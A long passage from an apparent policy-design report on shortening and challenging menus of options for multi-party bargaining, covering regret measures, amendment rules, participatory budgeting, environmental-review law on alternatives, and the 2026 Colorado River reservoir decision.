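In the running example, the best three options are the supported ones, a, b and e, and their maximum regret is zero. But if the parties then apply the Nash rule to this menu, they choose b instead of c, which reduces the second party's gain by 18 per cent. A menu with zero regret can still lead to this loss because regret is measured only over weighted sums, which don't include the Nash rule.

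The builder can prevent this by putting the winner on the menu first, then choosing the other options to minimise regret. With c fixed, the best menu is a, c and e. Its maximum regret is 5.4 per cent, which occurs when the first party's weight is about 0.63. At that weight b would have scored 70.8, and the best remaining options score 67. All three bargaining rules still choose c. But the first party no longer sees that b would give it 13 more than c, and the second no longer sees that d would give it 13 more than c.

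| Method | Three options kept | Nash choice | Who loses compared with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | a, c, e | c | Nobody |
| *k*-centre | a, c, e | c | Nobody |
| Hypervolume, best subset | b, d, e | b | Second party, by 12 |
| Hypervolume, greedy | b, c, d | c | Nobody |
| Smallest expected loss | a, c, e | c | Nobody |
| Smallest maximum regret | a, b, e | b | Second party, by 12 |
| The same, with the winner fixed | a, c, e | c | Nobody |

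Regret also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Xiao and Li (2021) point out in *Rank-Regret Minimization* that adding a constant to the scores can change which menu is best. If option a is missing from the menu, a user who cares only about the first party gets 80 instead of 100, a regret of 20 per cent. If every utility were 100 higher, the same loss of 20 would be a regret of 10 per cent. Measuring gains from the disagreement point gives the parties an agreed zero.

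Some researchers replace the ratio with a rank, so that the menu includes at least one of each party's top *k* options. This avoids the problem of the zero, but a rank doesn't show how much a party loses. Without e, the second party still has its second choice, d, but its best available gain drops from 125 to 80.

*Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) minimizes the average regret ratio rather than the maximum, because one improbable user can make the maximum high even when the menu suits almost everyone. That is reasonable for a shop with thousands of customers. But among ten parties to an agreement, the "improbable user" may be a party entitled to object, so the maximum is safer.

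With three or more parties, these problems are hard to solve exactly. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) proves that a general version is NP-complete in three or more dimensions, and gives approximate methods with guarantees. A builder who uses one of these methods should report the regret of the resulting menu, since calculating it is much easier than finding the best possible menu.

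### When the parties haven't agreed on a rule

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, choose a menu that works for many rules at once. They use a family of averages of the n parties' utilities,

*((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),*

where p runs from minus infinity to 1. At the lower end, the score is the smallest utility, as in the egalitarian rule. At p = 0, the formula's limit is the n-th root of the product, as in the Nash rule with disagreement utilities of zero. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average.

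The algorithm finds the best policy for a very low p, then searches for a higher p up to which that policy still reaches a chosen fraction of the best possible score, say 90 per cent. It finds the best policy for that new p and repeats the search until p reaches 1. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the menu's size that doesn't grow with the number of parties.

In a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, a menu of one policy reached about 71 per cent of the best score across the whole range of p, a menu of three reached 94 per cent and a menu of four reached 99.8 per cent. No menu in the three test settings needed more than ten policies. More policies didn't always help. In a taxi simulation, a menu of three reached 97 per cent and a menu of eight reached only 87 per cent, probably because the learning algorithm didn't always find the best policy.

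In the running example, c alone reaches at least 99.3 per cent for every p. The parties could take this as evidence that their dispute about the rule hardly matters here. But the second party would learn nothing about d or e from a menu containing only c. The family also leaves out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which the builder would have to run separately.

### Safeguards

1. **Publish the shortening rule before anyone sees the outcome vectors.** It should state the method, the number of options, the units, the reference point, the tie-breaks and how different two policies must be to count as separate. The table of methods shows why. A builder who already knows the five outcomes and wants b can choose exact hypervolume selection or weighted-sum regret, and defend either as standard practice.
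2. **Keep the winner and each party's best option.** The builder should identify these in the full verified set before removing anything.
3. **Leave the full set open to inspection.** Each party should be able to sort it by its own utility, see where every omitted policy ranks under the bargaining rule, and read the full description of any policy it asks for.
4. **Rerun the rule on the short menu and report any change.** If the menu includes the winner, the Nash rule with a fixed disagreement point will choose it again, so a different result exposes a mistake. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's choice can change even when the winner is present, if someone recalculates the ideal point from the menu. The result from the full set should stand.

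### Is this agenda control again?

Whoever shortens a menu decides which policies people read about, so every method of shortening it gives that person some of the power described earlier. Publishing the method in advance limits that power but doesn't remove it, because a builder who roughly knows the shape of the frontier can predict which party each method will favour. The parties can reduce this advantage by agreeing on two or three acceptable methods and picking one at random after the search ends.

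First running the rule on the full set reduces the menu writer's power much more, because the menu then affects the outcome only if people reject the winner. The menu writer still controls the alternatives if the replacement must come from the menu. If people can choose any policy in the verified set, leaving a policy off the menu only makes it harder to notice.

The builder can also report how much an omission could matter. If the menu is a, c and e, every omitted policy has a substitute on the menu that leaves each party at most 13 units worse off. If the menu is a, b and e, the limit is 25 units. The parties may still choose something worse than the substitute.

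Giving the parties the full list wouldn't put them in control either. Few people will read 300 policies, so whoever orders the list decides which ones get attention, and the default may gain support because people are tired. A published rule for choosing nine policies is easier to check than the effect of a list that most readers abandon after the first twenty.

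## Letting stakeholders add and challenge options

Parties who can read the whole verified set still can't choose a policy that nobody found. If they can add options, they no longer depend on a single proposer. This also tests coverage, because any omission that changes the outcome gives at least one party a reason to look for the missing policy. If the set lacks the policy that the rule would have chosen from the full frontier, the policy chosen instead can't dominate it, so at least one party is worse off unless the two have the same outcome. In the running example, if c is missing and the Nash rule chooses b, the second party is worse off, so it has good reason to look for c.

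A party may be unable to find an option missing from the list, perhaps because it has no engineers or has never imagined such a policy. A lack of challenges is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete, unless the parties had enough time, could run the search tools themselves and, in a trial, found options that the list's builder had hidden from them.

### Open and closed amendment rules

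Under a *closed rule*, a legislature votes on a proposal as it stands. Under an *open rule*, members can amend it first. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) modelled both rules for a group that divides a fixed sum by majority vote. An experimental paper of the same name (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) tested the model on groups of five students dividing $25. A randomly chosen member made the first proposal, and the money shrank by 20 per cent after each round without agreement.

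Under the closed rule, a failed vote leaves $20, and everyone has the same chance of proposing next, so each member can expect $4 on average. The proposer therefore needs to offer only $4 to each of two members. The proposer keeps $17, and the other two members get nothing.

Under the open rule, a second randomly chosen member either calls the vote or offers an amendment, which uses up a round. The proposer now has to offer two partners $6 each to stop them from amending, and keeps $13. The other two members still get nothing and would amend if chosen, so the first proposal has only a 50 per cent chance of passing.

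| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share, predicted | $17 | $13 |
| Proposer's share, observed average in accepted proposals | $8.30 | $6.21 |
| Two lowest offers combined, predicted | $0 | $0 |
| Two lowest offers combined, observed in the last five elections | $3.29 | $7.06 |
| Passed in the first round, predicted | 100% | 50% |
| Passed in the first round, observed | 96% | 75% |

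Under both rules, people shared more than the model predicts, but those who got least still did much better when proposals could be amended. In the last five elections, 65 per cent of proposals under the closed rule, which barred amendments, left two members with $2 or less between them, compared with 4 per cent under the open rule.

The drawback is delay, which in a large group can be worse than Baron and Ferejohn thought. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) point out that a member who would rather amend a proposal may still vote for it to avoid another round, so the proposer doesn't have to satisfy a majority in advance. In a patient legislature of 51, only 7 of the other 50 members would call the vote instead of amending. The expected delay is about six rounds, compared with one if 25 members would call the vote. If each round halves the value of the deal,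 delay destroys two-thirds of that value on average, and every member would have been better off under the closed rule. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee work under an open rule, followed by a closed vote of the whole legislature.

This delay arises because each amendment replaces the previous proposal and takes its own round. A bargaining rule that compares a whole list of options avoids this delay because all the parties can add to the list during the same few weeks.

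Before the parties see the AI's proposals, they should agree on the right to add options. Banks (1999), in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, modelled a legislature that chooses its amendment rule after seeing a committee's bill. In the model, when policies differ in more than one respect, a majority almost always chooses the closed rule, which bars amendments.

### How public processes handle new options

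On Polis, an online consultation platform, participants vote on one another's short statements and can write new ones. Adding a statement is very easy, but most statements are opinions or wishes, which a verifier can't check until someone turns them into policies. Statements added on the last day also have little time to collect votes. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite work that suggests using language models to cluster and summarise Polis input, but also raises concerns about misrepresentation. If a summary merges two statements, it may lose the difference that made one of them worth adding.

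Supporters of a Swiss popular initiative can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Parliament can't rewrite their text, but it can put a counter-proposal next to it on the ballot. Voters can approve both and say which they prefer if both pass. Before a reform approved in 1987, they couldn't vote yes to both. If 30 per cent wanted the initiative, 30 per cent the counter-proposal and 40 per cent no change, both proposals failed even though 60 per cent wanted change. A builder can do the same by leaving a party's option as written and listing any improved version as a separate option.

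In participatory budgeting, residents can propose projects as well as vote on them, but many proposals never reach the ballot. In Munich's 2025 round, 459 of 1,043 proposals (44 per cent) passed the admissibility check, and only the 20 with the most likes went to the final vote, according to *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026). In Poznań, 170 of 253 projects (67 per cent) reached the ballot after reviews and appeals, according to the City of Poznań's *Wyciąg z raportu ewaluacji Poznańskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2025* (2025).

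The reasons for rejection matter when designing such a process, because some have nothing to do with whether a project is any good. Radio Kraków's *681 projektów do budżetu obywatelskiego zostało pozytywnie zweryfikowanych* reports that 681 of 1,100 projects in Kraków passed the checks before appeals. Proposers withdrew or merged 45 others, 282 failed on legal grounds, and 92 failed on formal grounds, most often because the proposer hadn't supplied a list of supporters.

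São Paulo lets elected district councils contest reviewers' findings about whether proposals are feasible. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025) reports that reviewers judged 30 per cent of the prioritised proposals unfeasible, mainly because they conflicted with existing plans. Under a procedure introduced in 2025, councils had five business days to appeal on a structured form. Each district had 15 proposals under review, and councils filed an average of 6.8 appeals per district. The paper's figures don't show how many appeals succeeded.

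### Correction or manipulation?

A party may add an option it doesn't expect to win because doing so changes which other option the rule chooses. Suppose the list contains only a, b, c and d, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses b, as in the earlier removal table. If the second party adds e, its best available gain rises from 80 to 125, and the rule chooses c instead. The second party then gets 67 instead of 55, and the first gets 67 instead of 80.

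If e is feasible and safe, adding it corrects an omission, whatever the second party's motive, though the first party may call it manipulation. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares what each party gets with the best it could have had. With e feasible, the second party could have had 125 all along, and the first party got 80 only because the list was incomplete. A thorough search would have found e, and the rule would have chosen c without either party having to add anything.

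It becomes manipulation if the second party lies about e, for example by claiming that e is worth 140 to it. Policy c then appears to give it only 67/140 of its best gain, or 0.48. Policy d's smallest share is 0.50, so the rule chooses d, and the second party gets 80 while the first gets 50. The verifier can't detect the lie because it checks whether e is safe, not what e is worth. The builder should therefore fix the method for calculating each party's utilities before anyone adds options. Any option that moves the ideal point needs as careful a check as the winner. It must also leave every party at or above its disagreement utility, or a party could raise its ideal point with a policy that nobody else would accept.

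Both parties can add extreme options. If the list contains only b, c and d, the rule chooses c. When the first party adds a, the choice moves to b, and when the second party then adds e, it moves back to c. The additions end once each party's true best option is on the list, so if the builder searches for those options first, the parties have little to gain by adding more.

The Nash and egalitarian rules are immune to this tactic when the disagreement point is fixed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is also immune when the ideal point is fixed, but if the builder missed e, fixing that point makes the error permanent.

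None of these rules prevents a party from withholding an option. Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020), in *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting*, study this problem when people can propose only projects they have thought of. They prove that some participants will sometimes gain by withholding a project under any pair of rules in which the first shortlists enough projects to use the budget, where possible, and the second spends as much of it as it can. Suppose two people can fund one of two projects, and each has thought only of the one they like less. The person whose project would win does better by not proposing it, because the other project, which they prefer, is then funded.

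In another of their examples, five people can fund three projects. All five would rank the same project first, but only one of them has thought of it. If she proposes it, it wins along with two projects that aren't among her top three. If she proposes something else in its place, two of her top three win instead of one, and the others never hear of the project they would have liked best.

Rey and colleagues find that if every proposal goes on the list and people see the other proposals first, withholding one can't help someone who assumes the worst about how others will vote. This protection is partial because someone who can predict the votes, like the woman in the example, can still gain by withholding. A builder can make such predictions harder by collecting the parties' options before publishing any outcome vectors.

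### A challenge procedure

No existing process covers everything a verified pipeline needs, but a builder can combine parts of several. The procedure below assumes the parties have agreed on a bargaining rule and a disagreement point.

1. **Who may submit.** Any party may add an option. Outsiders may do so if one party sponsors the submission, since a supplier or a scientist may know of a policy that none of the parties has considered.
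2. **Form.** A plain description is enough if it explains what the policy would do and whom it would help. The builder turns it into a policy, and the submitter confirms that the draft matches the idea.
3. **Screening.** The builder calculates the option's outcome vector and first verifies the options that could change the result, using the same test as for undecided policies.
4. **Payment.** Whoever paid for the original search also pays for verification. Each party gets the same amount of computing time, and an option that changes the result doesn't count against it. A fee would deter parties with little money, whatever the quality of their options.
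5. **Deadlines.** The first window opens when the parties receive the verified set and the search tools. Poznań gave proposers 12 days to appeal and finished its list about a month after appeals opened, which seems a reasonable starting point for policies that don't take long to verify.
6. **Refusals.** The builder gives a written reason for every refusal, as some public bodies must do for public comments. Someone other than the builder hears appeals.
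7. **Success.** If a verified addition wins, it becomes the provisional choice, and the other parties get one shorter window to respond. The builder also finds out why the original search missed it and searches again for similar policies.
8. **Stopping.** The process ends when a window passes without changing the result, or after a number of windows fixed in advance.

Randomly selected residents could hear the appeals in a public decision. In New York City's *Borough Assemblies*, about 107 randomly selected residents chose which ideas went on the ballot. This took almost 20 hours over six sessions, so the process is probably too slow for a small dispute.

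When a challenge succeeds, the builder should widen the search, because the challenge may have revealed a flaw in the method. If the second party finds c after a weighted-sum search, the builder should suspect that the search missed other unsupported options too. A search with floors would then find d.

Under the Nash rule, the process can't cycle, because each successful addition has a larger product than the previous winner. The builder can limit the number of successful additions by requiring a minimum improvement. With b leading at 4,400 and the largest possible product at 12,500 (100 × 125), a minimum of 1 per cent allows at most 104 successful additions. A minimum of 5 per cent allows only 21, but it would also reject c, whose product is 2 per cent higher than b's. Because c gives the second party 12 more units than b, limiting the number of windows is safer than setting a high minimum.

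### Parties that can't draft a policy

A party may know what it needs but not how to turn that into a policy. Boston's participatory budgeting deals with this by having residents and officials draft together. Residents submitted over 1,300 ideas for spending $2 million, according to the City of Boston's *Ideas in Action*, and then helped prioritise a short list. At a later forum, described in the City of Boston's *Proposal Development*, 96 residents and 12 city departments drafted 12 proposals for the ballot.

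An AI assistant could do some of this work for each party. In Ravi and colleagues' experiment, 44 students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers before foreign ones. A language model predicted how much each of 90 interviewees would support a draft, and the students could revise it and see how the predictions changed. Students who could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views reported considering others' perspectives more, and their policies acknowledged more viewpoints.

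The experiment rewarded broad support, with a $50 bonus for the most popular proposals. It didn't test whether the students wrote better policies for a party they represented. An assistant that seeks broad support might concede too much of its party's position. To challenge the current winner, the assistant should start from its party's objectives and look for an option that improves that party's outcome and beats the winner under the bargaining rule.

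The assistants also need to be independent of the original proposer. If they all run on the model that proposed the first list, they may all miss the same policies. A shared assistant could also reveal one party's disagreement utility to another. Each party should control its own assistant and be able to choose a different model. The parties should also have equal computing power, so that the richest doesn't search the most.

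### Flooding, near-copies and delay

AI assistants also make it easy to submit thousands of options. Under the Nash rule, a hundred slightly different versions of b can't beat c, but if each takes an hour to verify and c is last in the queue, the deadline may pass before the verifier gets to c.

It helps to limit how many proposals each person can submit. Poznań allows three per resident, according to the City of Poznań's *Wyciąg z raportu ewaluacji Poznańskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2026* (2026). Such limits work best when the builder knows who the parties are, because on an open platform one person may control several accounts. A limit on proposals also doesn't stop someone from dominating the discussion. In Munich's 2026 round, one account wrote about 40 per cent of all comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

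The verifier can also take one option from each party in turn, so that only one copy of b comes before c instead of a hundred. Rey and colleagues' *equal-representation* rule applies a similar idea to shortlists. With five participants, each further project from the same person counts for a fifth as much as the previous one, so the rule gives priority to people with few projects on the list.

Their *median* rule deals with near-copies by clustering the projects, but they prove that participants can manipulate both rules. Under the median rule, someone can change the clusters by choosing which projects to submit. The builder should therefore use clustering only to decide which options to verify first, and keep the others in the queue. Relying on a language model to pick the most promising submissions is also risky, because *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) warns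 that simply asking a model to shortlist projects may miss the most popular ones.

A party that likes the status quo may want delay for its own sake, and could submit a complicated option on the last day and ask everyone to wait for the verifier. To prevent this, the provisional choice should stand when the final window closes, even if options are still in the queue. Parties who submit early should get a verdict or an explanation before that date, while those who submit late accept the risk of getting neither. If the parties can revise the policy later, the builder can carry unfinished options over to the next review.

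### Does the right to propose help losers accept the result?

*Losers' consent* is political scientists' term for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when it goes against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 181 online participants in the United States. They voted on three policies, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the researchers arranged for every decision to go against them. About half had first discussed their experiences and views in a 45-minute voice interview with an AI. A visualisation, shown to about half of the participants, arranged interviewees by their predicted support for each policy and played recordings of them describing their experiences.

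Among people who hadn't done the interview, the visualisation raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations. It also raised their willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). Among people who had done the interview, the visualisation raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing. The interview itself made people feel more heard but had no significant effect on most other measures.

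Nobody in this experiment could add, amend or challenge an option, so the experiment doesn't show whether being able to do so makes losing easier to accept. In follow-up interviews, some participants asked for ways to revise proposals, and one suggested checkboxes for the parts people wanted to go ahead. The decisions were also simulated, so no one had to live with the result. The researchers selected which interviewees to display so that the crowd's average support matched the outcome they had already chosen.

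Frechette and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because its participants could amend proposals under the open rule and the money was real. Under that rule, members voted for 91 per cent of first-round offers between $4.00 and $4.99 (42 of 46), compared with 69 per cent under the closed rule (25 of 36), although the model predicts that people who can amend will hold out for $6. This may mean that people accept a modest share more readily when they have had a chance to change it. But the same people voted many times, and the proposals under the open rule were also more equal. Voting on an offer also differs from accepting a decision after losing.

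Implementation may also matter, because a party that wins a challenge and then sees nothing happen is unlikely to trust the next one. Font et al. (2018) studied 571 proposals from local participation processes and found that cost, conflict with existing policy and support within the municipality strongly affected whether authorities carried them out.

A builder can use a mock negotiation to test whether having the right to add options affects how readily people accept the result. Only half the participants may add options, but everyone ends up with the same list and the same unfavourable result. Any difference in acceptance would then come from having had that right.

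## Meeting a legal duty to consider alternatives

The challenge procedure above is voluntary, but public bodies often have a legal duty to consider alternatives before they approve a dam, a road or a regulation. Courts therefore have long experience of judging whether a list of options is wide enough. They check whether an agency can defend the range it studied and the reasons it gave, so an agency can pass without knowing how close its options come to the Pareto frontier.

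### What American law requires

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must compare the proposed action with alternatives. Since a 2023 amendment, the Act has required a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. The agency must also analyse any environmental harm from taking no action.

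For decades the details came from rules that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978. The rules required agencies to evaluate all reasonable alternatives and to explain briefly why they had eliminated others. In 1981 the Council added guidance on decisions with endless possible alternatives. An agency deciding how much of a national forest to protect as wilderness, for example, might compare 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent. This comes close to a coverage standard, because every possible share is within 10 percentage points of one on the list. But options that are close in area can differ greatly in what the parties get from them. If a sawmill would survive with 40 per cent protected but close at 50, the list omits an option that would protect more than 30 per cent of the forest and keep the sawmill open.

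The Council withdrew its rules in April 2025, after the president ordered it to propose withdrawing them. Agencies now rely on the Act, court decisions and their own procedures. In July 2025, the Department of the Interior, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, moved most of its procedures from regulations into a handbook that it can change more easily.

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court considered who has to think of the alternatives. In part of the case, opponents of two nuclear reactors planned for Midland, Michigan, argued that the regulator should have considered energy conservation as an alternative to building them. The Court ruled against them, holding that an agency needn't discuss every imaginable option, and that people who want it to study an option must explain the option well enough for the agency to see why it matters. This puts much of the risk of a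 missing option on the party that would have gained from it. If neither the agency nor the second party in the running example thinks of policy c, leaving it out probably breaks no rule.

The Court was stricter about an option that was already before the agency. In *State Farm* (1983), the US road safety regulator had withdrawn a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, mostly belts that owners could detach, so the regulator concluded that the rule might save few lives. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because the regulator had never considered changing the rule to require airbags. The decision applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers federal decisions generally, so the duty goes beyond environmental law. In 2004 the Court added that some flaws in an environmental review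 may be so obvious that nobody needs to point them out.

*Seven County* (2025) made it harder to challenge an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. An 88-mile railway would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, and an appeals court had faulted the regulator for not studying the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to defer to agencies' choices that fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. The dispute was about effects, but judges can apply the same reasoning to the range of alternatives.

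The Court also said that a flawed statement need not cancel a project's approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might have decided differently with a better one. A challenger who proves that an option was missing may therefore also have to show that the agency might have chosen it. This resembles the standard under which a set is complete as long as it contains the option the rule would have selected.

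### What European law requires

Two EU directives impose this duty. The directive on environmental impact assessment covers individual projects. Since a 2014 amendment, it has required the developer's report to describe the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, compare their environmental effects, and give the main reasons for choosing among them. The 2001 directive on strategic assessment covers plans and programmes, such as a regional transport plan. It requires the public authority itself to identify, describe and evaluate reasonable alternatives, taking into account the plan's objectives and geographical scope.

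Under the project directive, a developer who studied few alternatives has little to describe. In *Holohan* (2018), a case about a road scheme in Kilkenny, Ireland, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the developer must provide information on the environmental effects of every main alternative it studied, even one it rejected early, and give reasons for its choice. The rejected alternatives did not need full assessments of their own. A builder who keeps the candidate log recommended earlier would have most of the material for such a report, but the log would not include options that nobody considered.

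### What the tests have in common

| Criterion | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose sets the range | Alternatives must meet the purpose and need of the proposal | Alternatives to a plan must reflect its objectives and geographical scope |
| Doing nothing is included | The agency analyses a no-action alternative | The report describes how the environment would change without the plan or project |
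| Rejected options need reasons | The agency must explain its choices well enough for a court to review them | The developer or authority gives its main reasons for what it chose |
| Not every variant is required | A reasonable range of feasible alternatives | Reasonable alternatives |

The stated purpose of an action has the most influence on the list of alternatives, and the body proposing the action usually writes that purpose. American courts don't let an agency define its purpose so narrowly that only one option fits, but they give it broad discretion. Environmental groups challenged a 2016 plan for Glen Canyon Dam, arguing that its purpose statement should have mentioned climate change and that the omission had led to an inadequate range of alternatives. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments in *Save the Colorado v. Usdoi*, citing agencies' "considerable discretion"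 to define the scope of their projects. It judged the range of alternatives against the purpose the agency had stated.

### Who supplied the options for the Colorado River

The same dam is central to a much larger decision. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and the main rules for running its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. Four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and three Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada) share the river with 30 Native American tribes and Mexico. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) puts the two lakes' combined contents in August 2026 at 12.5 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), the lowest since Lake Powell began filling in 1963. In a normal year, the Lower Basin states alone are allowed to use 7.5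 million acre-feet.

The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior agency that runs the dams, began asking the public for ideas in June 2022 and formally opened the environmental review a year later. The Upper and Lower Basin states sent in rival proposals in March 2024 and revised them the following winter. Tribes, conservation groups and other federal agencies also contributed. According to the bureau's draft impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), bureau staff held over 100 meetings about this input, modelled the more detailed proposals and worked with the proposers to refine them.

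Reclamation also ran a public web tool from December 2023 to March 2026 that let users design a strategy for operating the reservoirs and see how it performed in a model. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) says the tool's 500-plus strategies informed the alternatives. The tool helped people test strategies, but Reclamation doesn't describe any of them as the product of an evolutionary search or another algorithm. Using the tool didn't count as formal input, so anyone who wanted Reclamation to respond to a particular strategy had reason to submit it as a comment too.

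The January 2026 draft compared five alternatives. The table lists them as the final statement describes them, and the last row shows the option that Reclamation added in July. Amounts are in millions of acre-feet a year, and the cuts include an assumed reduction for Mexico.

| Alternative | Main source | Usual release from Lake Powell | Largest Lower Basin cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | Required under NEPA | 8.23 | 0.6 |
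| Basic Coordination | Reclamation | 7.0 to 9.5 | 1.48 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Tribes and federal agencies | 4.7 to 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Conservation organisations | 5.0 to 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Supply Driven | Talks with the seven states | 65% of the river's average natural flow over three years | 2.1 |
| Preferred (July 2026) | Reclamation, using concepts from states and tribes | 5.0 to 12.0 | 3.6 |

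Doing nothing was hard to define because the dams have to release water under any policy and the current rules were about to expire. Reclamation based the No Action Alternative on the guidance in force before 2007. This gave it a legal baseline that did not reflect current operations, so the draft modelled those with a separate set of assumptions. A builder who sets a disagreement point also has to decide what "no agreement" means, since it may be either today's arrangement or whatever follows when that arrangement expires.

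None of the states' proposals became a complete alternative. Reclamation concluded from preliminary modelling that the Upper and Lower Basin plans both lacked a proper basis for operating the two lakes together, and that the revisions hadn't solved this. It used elements of the plans in the Enhanced Coordination and Supply Driven alternatives. It also included most of a proposal by the Gila River Indian Community, spread across the alternatives but mainly in Enhanced Coordination.

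These are the kind of reasons the law requires, but splitting up proposals can make the list less complete. A party's own proposal is probably close to the best outcome it hopes for, so a list of hybrids may lack the ends of the frontier. Applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would require those ends if the proposals were feasible. The parties also couldn't use the draft to compare their full plans with the others on the same measures.

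Reclamation didn't name a preferred alternative in the draft because the seven states hadn't agreed on one and it wanted to leave room for a deal. Commenters therefore had five options to assess without knowing which one the government favoured.

### What commenters said was missing

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page reports 18,127 submissions on the draft, of which 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters. The number of submissions is a poor measure of how many new options they contained.

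The dispute over the list had started a year earlier, in February 2025, when negotiators for the three Lower Basin states asked Interior to retract Reclamation's preliminary report on the alternatives (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025). In a letter that month, the Lower Basin states (2025) argued that Reclamation had to model whether every alternative complied with the Colorado River Compact, the 1922 agreement that divides the river between the basins. They wanted Reclamation to show what would happen after a "Compact Call", in which the Lower Basin demands water that it believes the Upper Basin owes. An alternative could look feasible in the model but still break the Compact, and then it arguably didn't belong on the list.

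Nevada made this argument about the whole draft. In comments dated 2 March 2026, the Southern Nevada Water Authority and Colorado River Commission of Nevada (2026) argued that none of the five alternatives complied with the Compact. In a covering letter, Entsminger and Witkoski, who represent the state on the river, asked Reclamation to fully consider three further options: the Lower Basin states' alternative, Nevada's own approach, and repairs to the river outlet works at Glen Canyon Dam.

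The request for repairs shows how a purpose can exclude a whole kind of option. The outlet works are the only way to release water from Lake Powell once its surface falls below 3,490 feet, and Interior doubts that they could do so safely for long. Much of the plan is meant to keep the lake above that level, partly by sending less water to the Lower Basin. If engineers could make the outlets reliable, Reclamation might be able to let the lake fall further. But the stated purpose was to update the guidelines for managing the reservoirs, and Reclamation built every alternative from the same four elements: cuts and surpluses at Lake Mead, coordination of the two lakes, storage of conserved water, and actions upstream of Lake Powell. Even a thorough search over those four elements would not produce a plan to repair the dam.

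### The option that arrived last

The July 2026 final statement kept the five alternatives and added a sixth, the Preferred Alternative. The Preferred Alternative sets principles, a process and outer limits, which Reclamation calls "sideboards", for ten years, but doesn't fix how the reservoirs will operate. Within those limits, Interior will normally issue new operating guidelines every two years. In 2023 Interior planned guidelines that would last about 20 years, but it dropped that plan when the states failed to agree.

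Interior writes that the new option was within the range of the draft's alternatives. That is true of its largest cut, 3.6 million acre-feet, which is between the draft's lowest and highest figures. But each of the earlier action alternatives specified how to run the reservoirs, while the new option leaves most of that to later decisions. In its formal decision, Interior set a maximum for the Lower Basin's cuts but declined to adopt the specific amounts and shares it had modelled for the Preferred Alternative.

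How a shortage is divided matters as much as its size. The final statement models two methods. One is the Lower Basin states' proposal of 1 May 2026 for 2027 and 2028. The other follows the legal order of priority among water rights, which applies if the states make no agreement. The table applies both methods to a shortage of 1.5 million acre-feet, using the statement's percentages.

| | States' proposal | Legal priority |
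|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 |
| Mexico (assumed) | 250,000 | 250,000 |

These two policies would count as one in a list that varied only the size of the shortage, although under legal priority Arizona loses about 400,000 acre-feet more and California loses nothing. Reclamation modeled both, but someone who builds a list and judges its coverage by design settings instead of the outcomes for each party could easily leave one out.

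Legal priority also works like the default outcome if the talks about 2029 and later fail. For a shortage of this size, California would be better off with no deal, so the other two states may have to offer it something else. If the shortage reached 3.6 million acre-feet, California would lose about 922,000 acre-feet under legal priority, or 21 per cent of its normal share, which would give it a stronger reason to negotiate.

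The timing of the new option limited who could challenge it. Reclamation developed the Preferred Alternative in the spring, after comments on the draft had closed on 2 March, so it was not among the options on which the public had commented. The states were still talking to Reclamation and could get their May proposal into the plan after the deadline. Grist's *Nevada preached peace on the Colorado River* (2026) notes that the tribes hold large water rights but are not formal members of the negotiations among the states.

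### The decision and the lawsuits

Interior adopted the framework on 21 August 2026 and issued the first two-year guidelines the same day. These cut the Lower Basin's yearly use by 1.25 million acre-feet in 2027 and 2028. The cuts are 27.1 per cent for Arizona, 16.7 for Nevada and 10 for California (National Law Review, *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*, 2026). The plan requires no new cuts from the Upper Basin. Its states had argued that they already use less when there is less snowmelt (KJZZ, *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River*, 2026).

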